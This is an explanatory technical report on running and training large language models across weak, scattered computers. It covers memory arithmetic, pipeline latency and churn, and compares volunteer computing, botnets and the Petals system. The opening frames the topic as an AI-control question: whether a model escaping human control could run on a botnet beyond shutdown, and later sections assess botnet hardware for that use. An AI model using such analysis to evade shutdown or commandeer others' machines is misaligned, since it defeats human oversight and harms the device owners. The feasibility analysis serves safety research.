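# Running and training large AI models across many weak, scattered computers

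## What a large model needs from the machines it runs on

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, using a very large set of learned numbers called parameters or weights. The companies that build the largest models train and run them in data centres, on specialised chips with very fast links between them. Researchers, start-ups and hobbyists have tried to do the same work on scattered machines connected only by the ordinary internet. Most of them want cheaper or more widely shared AI. Their results also matter for safety, because if a large model could run on thousands of ordinary computers, switching off data centres would not remove it.

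Proposals for keeping AI under control often assume that somebody can turn it off. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that publishing a model's weights does not by itself make this impossible, because running the model at scale still takes specialised hardware that few people can afford and that mostly sits in central clusters. A network of equals with no coordinating machine might remove this last point of intervention for both training and running models, though they do not estimate how well ordinary machines would do the work. In a stronger version of the worry, an AI system escapes human control and runs on a botnet, a set of malware-infected machines that someone controls without their owners' consent. Whether either scenario is feasible depends on how much memory the model takes up, how much data the machines must exchange and how quickly,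 and what happens when one of them drops out.

### How a model produces text

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. For every token, a layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by its parameters in several steps and passes a list of the same length to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the software uses these probabilities to pick the next token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which describes one of the largest models with published weights, lists 93 layers. The layers have to run in order because each one needs the previous layer's output.

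Inference, the running of a trained model, has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, passing all its tokens through each layer together. In decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. Every token of the answer therefore requires a full pass through all the layers. Each pass involves little arithmetic compared with the number of parameters the chip must fetch from memory, so when the model is generating a single text, memory speed usually limits decoding speed.

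One part of each layer, called attention, relates the current token to all the earlier ones. To avoid recomputing the earlier tokens at every step, the machine stores the intermediate results that attention needs in a key-value cache, which grows with the length of the text. Developers have shrunk this cache a great deal. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), an overview on a Korean forum for machine-learning programmers, reports that the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek must keep 890 bytes of cache per token in fast memory, about 1/437 of what the company's 2023 model needed. At those rates, a text of a million tokens takes up less than 1 GB, compared with about 390 GB for the older design. The cache also ties a text to particular machines. If a model's layers are spread over several computers, each computer holds the cache for its own layers, and that part of the cache is lost when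 the computer disconnects.

### How training differs

Training starts with the same pass through the layers, called the forward pass, on text whose continuation is already known. The software measures the error in the model's prediction. A backward pass then runs from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter to reduce the error. A procedure called the optimizer then adjusts the parameters. Each repetition of this process, called a step, handles a whole batch of text, so training on a trillion tokens in batches of 4 million takes 250,000 steps.

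Training also needs far more memory per parameter than inference does. Common optimizers store running averages of past gradients, called the optimizer state. In a widely used set-up, each parameter has a 16-bit working value and a 16-bit gradient (4 bytes), plus a 32-bit master copy and two 32-bit averages (12 bytes). That makes 16 bytes per parameter before counting activations, which the machine also has to keep from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

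### The memory rule and the largest open models

For inference the basic rule is one multiplication:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB if each parameter is stored in 16 bits (2 bytes), and 0.5 TB if each is stored in 4 bits (half a byte). Converting parameters to a smaller format is called quantization, and it reduces the model's accuracy somewhat.

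Only models whose weights anyone can download matter for this question. The largest in autumn 2026 appears to be Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 5 November. It ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on a leaderboard based on real users' sessions with AI agents, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT Home. Figures for two of its rivals come from the guides *Qwen3.8* and *Mistral Large 4* by Unsloth, a company that makes compressed versions of open models. Figures for the fourth model come from its maker, DeepSeek (2026). The last two columns are calculated with the memory rule.

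| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.8 TB | 1.2 TB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 2 TB | 0.5 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 8 billion (input), 16 billion (output) | 1.1 TB | 0.28 TB |

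Real files are slightly larger than the rule predicts. Moonshot stores the weights of Kimi K3, the July 2026 model from which it developed K3.1 Pro, in a 4-bit format, but the files still take up about 1.56 TB, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. Part of the extra size comes from the scaling factor that such formats keep for each small block of numbers, and some parameters presumably stay at higher precision. The full 16-bit Qwen model takes up 4.9 TB, and Mistral Large 4 takes up 1.1 TB at 8 bits. A machine also needs memory for the cache and working data, so Unsloth recommends 630 GB for the 4-bit Mistral model, compared with the 500 GB that the rule gives.

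Compression can go further. Unsloth's smallest version of Mistral Large 4 is 223 GB, an average of 1.8 bits per parameter. By Unsloth's own measurements, it keeps 91% of "top-1 accuracy", which is roughly how often the compressed model's first choice of token matches the original's. A 378 GB version keeps 95%. It is hard to tell from these figures how much compression matters in practice. A different first choice is often harmless, since many words will do, but an agent that works through tens of thousands of tokens has many chances to go wrong.

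The list is also changing, with some new models larger and others smaller. MiniMax, another Chinese company, announced a model with 2.74 trillion parameters in early December 2026, and TrustList's *MiniMax M4* says the company has promised to publish the weights once safety evaluations are finished. DeepSeek is retiring its 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro in favour of V4.1-Flash, which has about a third as many parameters. DeepSeek says the newer model was better and faster in tests by several parties, but it did not publish the data. If the claim is right, the memory needed for a given level of ability can fall by about two thirds within one generation of models.

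### Why using few parameters does not save memory

The gap between the two parameter columns comes from a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary "dense" transformer uses every parameter for every token. In a mixture of experts, most layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small routing step selects a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts per layer and selects 16, with two more that every token uses. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so K3 needs about 0.2 trillion operations per token, while a dense model of the same size would need 5.6 trillion.

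None of this reduces the storage a model needs. The choice of experts changes from token to token and from layer to layer, and Featherless, a company that sells access to hosted models, explains that nobody can predict which ones the next token will need. All of them must therefore be in memory, or generation stalls while the machine loads one from disk. In *MiniMax-M3.1-Flash*, Unsloth advises users to plan for holding all the weights in memory, though only 23 billion of that model's 428 billion parameters are active at a time.

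Qwen4, a newer and much smaller model, is a partial exception because it keeps some of its parameters in a lookup table from which the software reads only the few rows it needs. According to Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, the 8-bit version is a 62.3 GB download but takes up 40.5 GB of memory when the table is left on disk. The saving of about a third is useful, but most of the model still has to be in memory.

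This design reduces the arithmetic enough for modest chips to handle, but it doesn't reduce the memory the model needs. A graphics card in a home computer has at most tens of gigabytes of fast memory (VRAM), so a 1.56 TB model has to be split into many pieces. No single data-centre chip can hold it either. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for serving K3 to users, according to Thunder Compute, a firm that rents out graphics processors.

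### Three ways to divide the work

Engineers divide a model's work among machines in three main ways, which differ in what data the machines must send over the network and how often. In this report, a node is one participating machine, or a tightly connected group of chips that acts as one.

Data parallelism gives every node a full copy of the model and different training text. The nodes compute their gradients separately and then average them in an exchange called an all-reduce, after which all copies make the same update. This takes one exchange per training step, according to *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Other methods exchange data more often, but each exchange here is large because the gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters. *AGORA* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues,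 2026) adds that the usual form of all-reduce moves about twice the gradient's size over each participant's link. For a model of 10 billion parameters at 16 bits, that is about 40 GB per step, which takes about 18 minutes at 300 megabits per second. For inference, independent copies of the model answer different users and exchange nothing. In both training and inference, each node must be able to hold the whole model.

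Pipeline parallelism gives each node a group of consecutive layers, and each node sends its activations to the next. During decoding, a conventional transformer as wide as Kimi K3 sends only 7,168 numbers per token between nodes, about 14 kB at 16 bits. Prefill sends activations for every token in the prompt, so a 10,000-token prompt produces 143 MB at each boundary between nodes. Training sends large blocks of activations forward and equally large blocks of gradients back. Because the layers run in order, only one node at a time can work on an undivided batch. Engineers keep more nodes busy by splitting the batch into micro-batches that pass through the nodes one after another.

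In tensor parallelism, each chip multiplies by its own slice of a layer's parameters, and the chips must combine their partial results before the calculation can continue. According to Epoch AI, they do this after every one or two matrix multiplications, more often than in any other method, so engineers use tensor parallelism only over the fastest links. At two exchanges per layer, a model with 93 layers needs 186 exchanges for each token it generates. Because the chips work on the same token at the same time, tensor parallelism can produce a single answer faster, which a pipeline cannot do.

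Mixture-of-experts models can also be split by putting different experts on different chips. This too requires communication in every layer, first to send tokens to their experts and then to collect the results.

Large training runs combine these methods and match each to a suitable link. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips using tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, and also split long texts across chips.

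### Data-centre links and internet links

According to Avraham and colleagues, chips inside a server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second. Servers in the same data centre exchange tens of gigabytes per second, and a message between them takes a few millionths of a second to arrive. For participants on the internet, the researchers assume hundreds of megabits per second and a round-trip time (the delay for a message to reach another machine and the answer to return) of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Many household connections are slower than that, especially for sending.

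A link of 50 gigabytes per second between servers carries 400,000 megabits per second, more than a thousand times as much as a 300-megabit internet link. The difference in delay is even larger, a factor of 10,000, with 5 microseconds between servers and 50 milliseconds over the internet. This delay almost rules out tensor parallelism over the internet. At 40 milliseconds for each of its 186 exchanges, the 93-layer model would wait over seven seconds per token. At 9 microseconds, which Epoch AI takes as a reasonable value for a cluster, it would wait less than two milliseconds. Avraham and colleagues therefore use only pipeline and data parallelism, both modified, in their system for training over the internet.

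### Time per token across a chain

Pipeline parallelism is therefore the natural way to run a model that is too big for any one node, and its speed in decoding follows from a simple sum. Let the token pass through nodes 1 to n. Then

T = Σᵢ (cᵢ + dᵢ + m / bᵢ)

where T is the time for one token, cᵢ is the computing time on node i, dᵢ is the one-way delay of the link that leaves it, m is the size of the message and bᵢ is the bandwidth of that link. The last link carries the result back to the start, because the next token cannot begin without it.

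A token that passes through 20 nodes in turn might need 10 milliseconds of computing at each node, 40 milliseconds of delay on each link, and about 1 millisecond to send each 14 kB message at 100 megabits per second. That adds up to 20 × 51 milliseconds, or about one second per token, and link delay accounts for four fifths of it. The same nodes on data-centre links would need about 0.2 seconds.

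Splitting the same layers over more nodes of equal speed doesn't change the total computing time, but each new link adds a delay. Short chains are therefore fastest, and a few machines with a lot of memory are faster than many with little. The formula also covers only one text at a time. Node 4 can work on one user's token while node 5 works on another's, so a slow chain can still produce a lot of text in total if it handles many requests at once. A pool that takes a minute per sentence may be useless for conversation but adequate for running a thousand jobs in parallel that aren't urgent.

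### Bandwidth, delay and churn

It is tempting to lump these together as "the internet is slow and unreliable", but improvement in one does little for the others.

Bandwidth mainly determines how long it takes to send large messages, such as gradients, long prompts and model weights. Programmers can reduce the delay by sending fewer bits, sending less often, or overlapping the transfer with computation. In the example above, ten times the bandwidth would save less than a millisecond per node in decoding, but for a prompt of 10,000 tokens it would cut the transfer over each link from 11 seconds to about one.

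Delay governs small messages that something else is waiting for, and no compression helps with it. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres per second, so 10,000 kilometres cost 50 milliseconds each way on any connection. The remedies are to place the nodes closer together, to have fewer of them in the chain, or to get more work out of each trip. Training meets the same wall. Epoch AI derives a ceiling on the number of parameters N for a run that relies heavily on tensor parallelism:

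N ≤ t · B / (80 · L · d)

Here t is the length of the run, B the batch size in tokens, L the number of layers and d the delay per exchange. The 80 is four exchanges per layer and step multiplied by 20 training tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb. For a three-month run with a batch size of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, Epoch AI calculates a ceiling of 400 trillion parameters, far above any existing model. With a delay of 40 milliseconds, the ceiling falls below 100 billion, even if bandwidth were infinite.

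Churn, the continual joining and leaving of nodes, would be a problem even with perfect network links. A chain of nodes works only while every node in it does. If each node has a 99% chance of staying for the next hour, a chain of 20 survives the hour intact 82% of the time, and a chain of 200 only 13%. These figures assume that nodes leave independently. If nodes tend to leave together, as home computers in one region might at night, the chain breaks less often than this, but each break is more likely to remove several nodes at once. Data centres have failures too. The Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, but its operators could swap in a spare machine and restart from a saved copy. Avraham and colleagues explain that this fails in an open pool because standard training software fixes the list of participants at the start. A single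 departure stalls the exchange of data and then ends the job, so a run whose nodes leave every few minutes would spend its time restarting.

Keeping replicas, several nodes with the same layers, lets another node take over when one is lost. A replacement that starts empty must first download its share of the weights, which takes 13 minutes for 10 GB at 100 megabits per second. It must then obtain or rebuild the lost part of the key-value cache before text generation can continue. Replicas that already hold the weights avoid the download, but they use more memory, which is already scarce. Three copies of Kimi K3's files take up 4.7 TB.

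## Folding@home and botnets: what large pools of ordinary machines contain

Volunteer computing projects and botnets have brought together a million or more ordinary machines over the internet. In volunteer computing, people donate their computers' idle time to research, and botnet operators take over devices without the owners' permission. Nobody built either kind of pool to run a language model, but both give an idea of how much memory and computing power such machines have, how fast they can send data and how long they stay in the pool.

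### How Folding@home divides its work

Folding@home, a volunteer project founded in 2000, simulates how proteins move. A simulation calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny step forward in time and repeats. Each step depends on the one before, much as each layer of a language model depends on the previous layer. When the project began, simulating the folding of even a small protein could take a single computer thousands of years, as Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2020) explain in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*.

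The researchers got around this by replacing the single long simulation with a great many short ones that start from different shapes. They combine the results into a Markov state model, a statistical map of the protein's shapes and how likely it is to change from one to another. The short simulations, called work units, don't depend on each other.

A volunteer's machine contacts the project's servers only to fetch a work unit and to return the result. In between, it computes alone for tens of minutes to a few days. An old laptop takes longer than a new gaming PC, but no other machine is waiting for it. If an owner switches a machine off for good, the project loses at most one unit's work and can give that unit to another volunteer. Network delay hardly matters, since a tenth of a second is negligible compared with an hour of computing.

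Not all of the research divides this neatly. To find good starting shapes for the coronavirus's spike protein, Zimmerman and colleagues ran simulations in rounds on Microsoft's commercial cloud, 22 at a time, using the results of each round to choose where the next should begin. Volunteers' computers then did most of the work, starting from the selected shapes and running more than a millisecond of simulated time for that protein.

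Volunteers have also contributed to AI training when the work could be divided in the same way. *GPT@home*, by Gensyn, a company that builds a network for decentralised AI training, gives the example of Leela Zero, which plays the board game Go. Between 2017 and 2021, Leela Zero played over ten million games against itself on volunteers' machines. The games could run anywhere because none needed the result of another still in progress.

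### What the peak figure measures

Folding@home grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months in early 2020, because people wanted to help with Covid-19 research. By the project's own count, it peaked that April at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP (arithmetic operations) per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a 100-day training run at that rate would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to what developers used for GPT-4 and Llama 3. When Epoch AI published the estimate in December 2025, that was no longer enough for a leading model. The largest AI data centres could by then deliver about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second in training, more than 100 times Folding@home's peak.

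The peak overstates how much computing power was running at once, because the public total included every machine that had returned work in the previous 50 days (Shilov 2020, *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale*). Zimmerman and colleagues counted only machines active within three days, made cautious assumptions about their speed and estimated 1.01 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that rate, 100 days would give about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

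Graphics processors supplied about 94% of this power, though they were a small part of the hardware. The researchers counted roughly 280,000 graphics processors and 4.8 million ordinary processor cores. They credited each graphics processor with 3.53 trillion operations per second and each core with 0.0127 trillion, so one graphics processor was worth nearly 280 cores. The 3.53 trillion figure is the number of operations an ordinary processor would need for the same work; the unconverted figure is 1.67 trillion. The researchers also assumed cards slower than a model from 2014, and the same number of today's cards would deliver much more. A pool of devices without graphics cards would have much less power per device.

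### Why the total misleads for language models

The conversion to a training run assumes that the machines can spend their time computing, but slow connections can keep them from doing so. In Epoch AI's own example, home computers train DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, by plain data parallelism over connections that upload 60 megabits per second. At 32 bits per number, sending and receiving the gradients once would take about eight days. The training run has about 235,000 steps, so communication alone would take some 5,000 years.

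The arithmetic is minor by comparison. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens needs about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At its peak rate, Folding@home would do that much computation in 16 days. The example also leaves out memory. At 16 bytes for each of the model's parameters, training would need more than 10 TB on each home computer.

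Epoch AI considers much larger training runs over the internet feasible with methods that send less data, less often. It mainly doubts that their organisers can gather enough computing power. The 5,000-year figure applies to an unmodified data-centre method used over home connections. Even so, a pool's total FLOP per second is only an upper limit, and how close the pool can get to it depends on the job.

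Protein simulation also suited the volunteers' machines because it needs little memory. The largest system in the coronavirus work had about 450,000 atoms. Storing a position and a velocity for each, as six 4-byte numbers, takes 11 MB. The software needs more memory for working space, but each machine can still hold its complete problem. When a language model is split by layers, no machine can hold the whole model, so the machines have to pass data along for every token. In the example of a 20-node chain that takes one second per token, every node must receive and send a message 3,600 times an hour. A Folding@home machine might exchange data twice in that time.

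### Botnets of household devices

Botnets are larger than most volunteer projects, but they consist of different machines. Mirai appeared in August 2016 and spread through devices that still had their factory passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al.) tracked it for seven months and found that it infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, settled at 200,000 to 300,000 and later peaked at about 600,000. Its operators used it for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood websites with traffic.

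Mirai's victims were mainly cameras, video recorders and routers, with some printers. In slides for the same study, Antonakakis, April and Ma classify infected devices by the information the devices displayed to web browsers. Cameras and video recorders made up 36.8%, routers 6.3% and network storage drives 0.2%, while 56.4% remained unidentified. Cameras and recorders were therefore more than four in five of the identified devices. About 74% of the malware samples were for three types of 32-bit processor, on which a program can normally address no more than 4 GB of memory. Cameras and routers usually have much less than that, often tens or hundreds of megabytes, and no graphics card.

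BADBOX 2.0, the largest known botnet of television devices in 2025, had over 10 million devices, according to Barracuda's *Top threat trends of the 2025 botnet landscape* (2026). All ran versions of Android that Google had not certified, which makes a device cheaper and less secure. Many already contained the malware when sold.

Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) describes a similar case that came to light in November 2026. Google and its partners shut down XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android television boxes. Google holds the manufacturer responsible for the malware, which was also found in karaoke machines, digital signs and remote healthcare devices. Cheap television boxes typically have 1 to 4 GB of memory, shared between the processor and a small built-in graphics unit. The operators made money in two ways that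 need many internet addresses but very little computing. They committed advertising fraud, and they rented out the owners' internet connections so that customers' traffic appeared to come from ordinary homes.

The highest count in 2026 is 13.5 million addresses from one botnet, which Qrator Labs blocked during a wave of attacks early in the year, according to its *Q1 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents statistics and overview* (2026). The United States accounted for 16% of them, Brazil for 13.6% and India for 6.5%. Qrator, which sells protection against such attacks, has followed the botnet since March 2025, when it blocked 1.33 million of the botnet's addresses during an attack. It does not break the 2026 total down by type of device, but other attack botnets of the period give some idea of the hardware. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks*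 lists video recorders, web cameras and Wi-Fi routers among the devices in four botnets that American authorities and their partners disrupted in March 2026. Mirai infected the same types of device, but television boxes have since become much more important. Kimwolf, one of the four botnets, infected millions of them, according to Krebs on Security, and Barracuda names uncertified Android devices as the main platform of the two largest botnets of 2025.

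Qrator's summary calls the 13.5 million "infected devices", but Qrator counted internet addresses. Internet providers reassign addresses, so one device can appear under many of them over time. Antonakakis and colleagues saw Mirai traffic from 55.4 million addresses in seven months, over 90 times the botnet's peak size, and warn against using such counts to measure size. Address counts can also be too low, because several infected devices in one home usually share an address. A wave of attacks is much shorter than seven months, so Qrator's count is probably less inflated than the Mirai one. Still, Akamai, which took part in the operation against the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets, estimates their size at 1 to 4 million devices. These were two of the largest attack botnets of 2025 and 2026, so a few million seems a safer figure for the largest ones than 13.5 million.

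### Botnets made of PCs

Ordinary PCs have far more memory than cameras or television boxes, so a botnet of PCs would be more useful for running a model. The best-documented recent example, Sality, had become small by the time it was disrupted. It had infected computers since at least 2003, and at its peak it gave its operator access to as many as a million machines, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). When American and European authorities disrupted it on 31 August 2026, they and the security company CrowdStrike cut off just over 15,000 computers, as Martin (2026) reports in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*.

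Sality had no central server, and its machines passed instructions directly to each other. CrowdStrike's researcher described the takeover of Sality as the most complex the company had carried out. The lack of a central server helps explain why Sality lasted for over two decades, but a network can last a long time even as it shrinks. A few thousand remaining machines can pass on instructions as well as a million can, whereas a model needs a minimum amount of memory at every moment.

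### How quickly the machines come and go

Studies of churn in botnets mostly cover small household devices. Mirai did not survive a restart, so unplugging a camera removed the infection until the botnet reinfected the camera. In *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*, Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023) followed two of Mirai's descendants, Hajime and Mozi, for more than eight months. New infections and losses roughly balanced each day, partly because devices restarted and then reappeared, so a botnet's size can stay steady even when many devices leave and join.

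Hajime, like Mirai, has to reinfect a device after it restarts. Mozi copies itself to the device's storage and restarts automatically, but it loses its working data and rejoins the network under a new identity. This makes little difference to a botnet that sends junk traffic, but a node running part of a language model would lose its part of the key-value cache at each restart, along with any weights held only in working memory.

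Mozi's devices were also less reliable than Hajime's. They answered messages less often, even after the researchers allowed for differences in how the two botnets communicate, and the evening slowdown of internet traffic in China seemed to affect them more. Böck and colleagues found that a device's network provider can affect how long it stays infected and how often it responds. Devices with the same provider may therefore fail together, whereas the earlier chain calculation assumed that nodes fail independently.

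Whole botnets can also shrink by about five sixths within a few months. Mirai fell from 600,000 devices at the end of November 2016 to about 100,000 three months later, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. The largest botnet that Qrator Labs observed shrank from 13.5 million to 2.09 million devices between the first and second quarters of 2026. In *Q2 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents* (2026), the company names a police operation in the United States, Canada and Germany as one possible reason and expects the largest botnets to grow again.

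### Malware that steals computation

Most botnets exploit a device's internet connection rather than its processor. The main exception, malware that mines cryptocurrency, is the nearest precedent for an unauthorised AI workload. Miners earn new coins by trying enormous quantities of numbers until one meets a condition set by the currency's rules. Monero, a currency popular with criminals, uses a calculation designed to run well on ordinary processors, so even a PC without a graphics card can earn them some money.

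In 2019 French police, working with the antivirus company Avast, took over the control server of Retadup, a worm that mostly installed cryptocurrency-mining software. They used the server to make the worm delete itself from more than 850,000 Windows PCs. Criminals can evidently use the processors of several hundred thousand PCs without the owners' consent for long enough to make a profit.

However, mining is about as easy to divide as Folding@home's simulations. Each PC tries its own numbers, needs nothing from the other machines, and sends a short message when it finds a good one. If a PC disappears, the operator loses only what it would have earned. The precedent is therefore good evidence that someone could steal a lot of computation, but weak evidence that the stolen machines could run one large program together. Mirai's hardware would have been poor even for mining. Antonakakis and colleagues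 suggest network storage drives as possible bitcoin miners, but these were only 0.2% of the devices in their slides.

Legitimate cryptocurrency mining shows how much hardware people will connect when it pays. Epoch AI values Bitcoin mining equipment at about $30 billion, roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI data centre. The two are comparable only in price, because Bitcoin miners use specialised chips that cannot run a language model.

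### Graphics cards and connections in the home

The graphics card is the most valuable part of a home computer for a language model, and projects that train models on home computers, such as Pluralis Research's, set minimum requirements for it. Steam, a large online shop for PC games, surveys its users' hardware every month. In 2025 the most common amount of graphics memory (VRAM) was 8 GB, on roughly a third of the machines, and only a few per cent had 24 GB or more. The survey covers gamers' computers, and many office PCs and laptops have no separate graphics card.

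Even people who donate GPU time to science have very mixed equipment. In *Top computers*, the volunteer project GPUGRID's ranking of its machines, a PC with a 4 GB card is 953rd and one with a 16 GB card is 954th. The 4 GB PC also lists 8 GB for its built-in graphics, but built-in graphics uses the PC's main memory, which is much slower than a card's own memory (VRAM).

Epoch AI takes 60 megabits per second as a typical household upload speed. At that speed, a home computer could exchange gradients in ten minutes for a model of up to about 600 million parameters. The record attacks give a rough idea of how fast infected devices can send data. According to Akamai, attacks by Aisuru and Kimwolf exceeded 30 terabits per second. Divided among 1 to 4 million devices, that is about 8 to 30 megabits per second each. The real speed may have been higher, since some devices probably took no part, but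 these were short bursts that a device might not be able to sustain.

Delay depends mostly on where the machines are. The botnet that Qrator followed had large shares in Brazil and India, and São Paulo and Delhi are more than 14,000 kilometres apart. Light in fibre takes at least 70 milliseconds to cover that distance one way, and routers and home Wi-Fi add to the delay. Grouping nearby machines would reduce the delay but shrink the pool.

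The table combines these figures. The memory sizes for devices and PCs are round values for common products, and the hours online are assumptions because the botnet counts measure infections, not daily use. The last column assumes that a model's weights can fill half of a machine's main memory or 80% of a card's VRAM, at half a byte per parameter. By this rule, a PC without a graphics card can hold a fairly large model, but it would run the model slowly. Devices in one home share its upload speed, so an infected television box and an infected PC behind the same router count as one connection.

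| Device class | Typical memory | Upload speed (megabits per second) | Hours online per day | Largest 4-bit model it could hold alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Router, camera or video recorder | 0.25 GB | 8–30 | 24 | 0.25 billion parameters |
| Android television box | 2 GB | 8–30 | up to 24 | 2 billion |
| PC without a graphics card | 8–16 GB | 60 | 8 | 8–16 billion |
| Gaming PC with a common card | 8 GB VRAM | 60 | 4 | 13 billion |
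| Gaming PC with a better card | 16 GB VRAM | 60 | 4 | 26 billion |
| PC with a top consumer card | 24–32 GB VRAM | 60 | 4 | 38–51 billion |

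## Petals: one large model run across volunteers' computers

Even the best home graphics card holds only about 50 billion parameters at 4 bits, so anything larger has to be spread over several computers. Petals was, as far as its developers knew, the first system to run models of that size on unreliable machines across the ordinary internet. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which was built around BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that the BigScience research collaboration had just released. Anyone could download BLOOM, but its weights take 352 GB at 16 bits, and few laboratories had enough graphics cards to run it. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) added a way to continue generating a text when machines drop out, along with most of the measurements.

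### The path of one token

A Petals server is a volunteer's computer whose graphics card holds several consecutive layers of the model. A client is the program someone runs to use the model. One computer can act as both.

The client stores BLOOM's embedding table, which holds 14,336 numbers for each of about 250,000 tokens. The table contains 3.6 billion parameters, about 2% of the model, and takes up most of the 12 GB of main memory that a client needs. To continue a text, the client looks up the numbers for the latest token and sends them to a server that holds the first layers. That server runs its layers, and the activations go to a server that holds the next ones. After the 70th and last layer, the client turns the output into a probability for each possible token, picks one and starts again.

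Activations can travel through the client or directly between servers. In the basic version, each server returns its result to the client, which forwards it to the next server, so every server adds a full round trip. Borzunov and colleagues recommend that each server send its result to the next server and the client at the same time. With 22 servers and a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds, network delay alone would add 2.2 seconds per token in the basic version and about 1.2 seconds in the direct version.

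Before any of this, the client must find out which servers hold which layers. Petals servers regularly post their layers and measured speed in a distributed hash table, a directory that the participants store jointly instead of keeping a central list. In the usual design, every machine and every entry has an identifying number, and each entry is stored on the machines whose numbers are closest to its own. To find an entry, a machine queries the machines it knows with the closest numbers, which refer it to closer ones, so a search among a thousand machines takes about ten steps at most.

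### Choosing servers and filling gaps

Several servers usually hold any given layer, and the client looks for the fastest complete chain. It estimates each server's time as the number of layers multiplied by the computing time per layer, plus the network delay, which it measures by sending the server a short test message. Finding the fastest chain is a shortest-path problem, like planning a route on a road map. A distant server with 30 layers can be faster than three nearby ones with ten each, because it saves two network trips. The client keeps its information about the servers up to date in the background so that it can switch to another chain quickly when a server leaves.

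Servers choose their own layers. Each one measures how many tokens per second its graphics card and its internet connection can handle, and posts the lower figure. When a new server joins, it adds up the posted figures for each layer across all the servers that hold that layer. The layer with the smallest total limits the speed of the whole network, so the new server loads a run of consecutive layers that includes it. If layers 1 to 40 can handle 60 tokens per second and layers 41 to 70 only 20, another copy of layer 5 would not make the network faster.

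When servers leave, the remaining ones may have to switch layers. Each server periodically simulates how total throughput would change if it switched and the others then reacted, and it switches only if throughput would rise by at least 20%. A lower threshold caused too many switches, and every switch erases the key-value caches for the layers the server drops.

Borzunov and colleagues tested this procedure with 206 simulated servers of varying speed, each able to hold between one and ten of the 70 layers. The number online varied over each day, from a peak of 100 to 110 to a low of 15 to 25. When servers picked layers at random, the network usually could not form a complete chain. With the full procedure it always could, and throughput mostly stayed within 10 to 15% of the best achievable. That is a good result given how little spare capacity there was at the quietest times, when 15 to 25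 servers averaging 5.5 layers each could hold roughly 80 to 140 layers, enough for only one or two copies of the model.

### Fewer bits, fewer machines

Petals servers need a graphics card with at least 8 GB of memory. At 16 bits, BLOOM's weights alone would fill 44 cards of the minimum size. Storing the weights at 8 bits halves this to 22, which also halves the number of trips per token and lowers the chance that some machine in the chain fails. The method keeps the unusually large values, about 0.1% of the total, at 16 bits because rounding them would do the most damage. On three standard language tests, BLOOM averaged 70.3% with 8-bit weights and 70.1% with 16-bit weights, a difference that is probably noise. Generating a single text was about 5% slower with 8-bit weights.

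Petals also compresses the activations to 8 bits before sending them, which halves the traffic without a noticeable loss of quality. One token's activations then take about 14 kB. The saving matters mainly for long prompts and large batches.

### Resuming a half-finished text

When a server disconnects, its part of the key-value cache is lost. Generating the text again from the start, or keeping no cache and reprocessing all earlier tokens at every step, becomes very slow for long texts.

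Petals keeps a second cache on the client. Each server stores the attention results for its own layers, and the client stores the inputs it has sent to each stage of the chain. If the server with layers 21 to 30 disappears after 1,000 tokens, the client finds one or more other servers that together hold those layers and sends them the 1,000 stored inputs. The replacements run the ten layers over all the inputs in a single pass, as in prefill, to rebuild the missing cache, while the other servers in the chain keep their caches and wait.

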